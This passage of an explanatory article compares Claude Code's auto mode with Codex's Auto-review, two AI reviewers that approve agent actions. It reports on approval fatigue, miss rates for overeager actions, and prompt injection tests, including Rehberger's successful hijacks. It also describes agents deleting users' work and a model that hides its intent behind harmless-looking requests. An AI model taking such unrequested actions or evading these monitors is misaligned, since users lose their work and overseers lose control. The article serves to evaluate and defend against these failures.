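| Sessions flagged for review | Anthropic | Serious unrequested harm in 6.3% with manual approval, 2.4% with auto mode |
| Prompt injection | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic | No successful attacks in auto mode |

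In the first test, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At one point, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran in either case.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode would have allowed only six of the commands the testers refused, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also became less careful during a session, catching about 17% of the commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

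This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, though the exact figure may not apply to people's own work. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and a programmer responsible for a live database might read more carefully. The 89% was also measured on clearly dangerous commands, so it is weak evidence about the ambiguous cases in which the classifier makes most of its known errors. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for people or the classifier in this test. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11%.

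Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. On those, the classifier caught about half the attacks it had previously missed, but now missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

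The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both attacks Anthropic had studied and attacks it had not. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement was general. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would normally do, so Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic did not report whether false alarms increased.

Some of the added information concerns the problem Wu and colleagues studied. The classifier's input now includes whether a repository is public before the agent sends code there, and whether there is unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it. This partly reverses Anthropic's original decision to give the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions.

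The comparison of real sessions is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model rate the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Users choose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so flagging more minor problems in auto mode would lower the share with serious harm even if serious harm was just as common.

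### Auto mode in everyday use

Companies that use auto mode have described their experience, although Anthropic selected and published these accounts. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), the payroll and benefits software company Gusto says that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. Most of these blocks could also be false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per check, a session with only 26 checks would have about a 10% chance of a false block even if the agent never tried anything dangerous.

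Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, goes back to checking each action by hand when working on production systems. Evan Magnussen, at the health technology company Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic likewise recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has since become the default in recent versions of Claude Code on every plan, at least in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also default to auto mode for users on three of its plans.

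### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. It has to ask for approval to do anything outside these limits. With Auto-review, a second AI agent decides whether to approve these requests instead of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues give the example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox with no review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the remaining 720. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

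The two systems differ in what they check and what the reviewer knows:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that need no check | Reading files, editing the project, commands the user has narrowly allowed | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, the agent's actions and some facts about the repository | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages and actions, and command outputs |
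| When it stops the agent | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |
| Published miss rate for overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's miss rates are not comparable because OpenAI invented its test cases and Anthropic collected real ones. OpenAI says its internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions for a test.

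Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI presents this figure as a measure of convenience. It does not measure accuracy, because OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with users' approvals, some of which may have been careless. If so, a few of the apparent false alarms were correct refusals.

Letting the reviewer read command outputs could help it identify who owns a file or a job, which Anthropic's classifier often could not determine. Reading those outputs also exposes the reviewer to any instructions an attacker has planted in them. OpenAI's reviewer can look for more information itself but rarely does, according to the *Auto-review* documentation.

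A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still refuse. This directly addresses the problem of vague consent, because the user has seen the specific action. It depends on the user reading the request carefully, which is more likely for an occasional refusal than for hundreds of routine requests.

Auto mode does not check edits inside the project, and Auto-review does not check anything Codex does inside the sandbox. An agent can still delete a user's work there. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless.

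### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the harmful intent belongs to whoever planted the instructions, not to the user or the agent. Auto mode has a separate check that scans incoming material and warns the agent if it looks like an attempt to take control. The classifier is a second defence, since the user has not asked for what the attacker wants.

Trajectory Labs tested 72 attack scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access and no reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the current rate may differ.

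The test is weak evidence about auto mode because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it, leaving it very little to prevent. With permission checks off, an average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about two in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. For Codex, by contrast, the reviewer stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

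A score of zero also does not mean that attacks are impossible. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the ten attempts at each scenario are likely to have similar outcomes. Treating each of the 72 scenarios as a single attempt raises the limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

In late August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacks on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that ran an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts. Anthropic told Rehberger that the system was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. The samples were very small. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports three sets of five runs, in which the attacks worked three, three and four times. Three successes in five runs are compatible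 with a true success rate from about 23% to 88%.

Rehberger's results and Trajectory Labs' can both be right, because Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of attacks it had developed against an older Claude model, while Rehberger was looking for an attack that worked on the newer one.

OpenAI's own tests showed a similar pattern. Auto-review refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases in three categories of attack, but people and automated systems trying to mislead it still found ways to get commands approved. Trębacz and colleagues say they do not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

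Willison, who wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's August results, had argued when auto mode launched that AI-based defences are inherently unpredictable. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Willison preferred a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. An agent in such a sandbox cannot send out data it cannot reach, even if an attacker controls it and the classifier has not detected the attack. But the user has to loosen those limits whenever a task needs something outside them, and a person or a program then has to decide whether to allow it.
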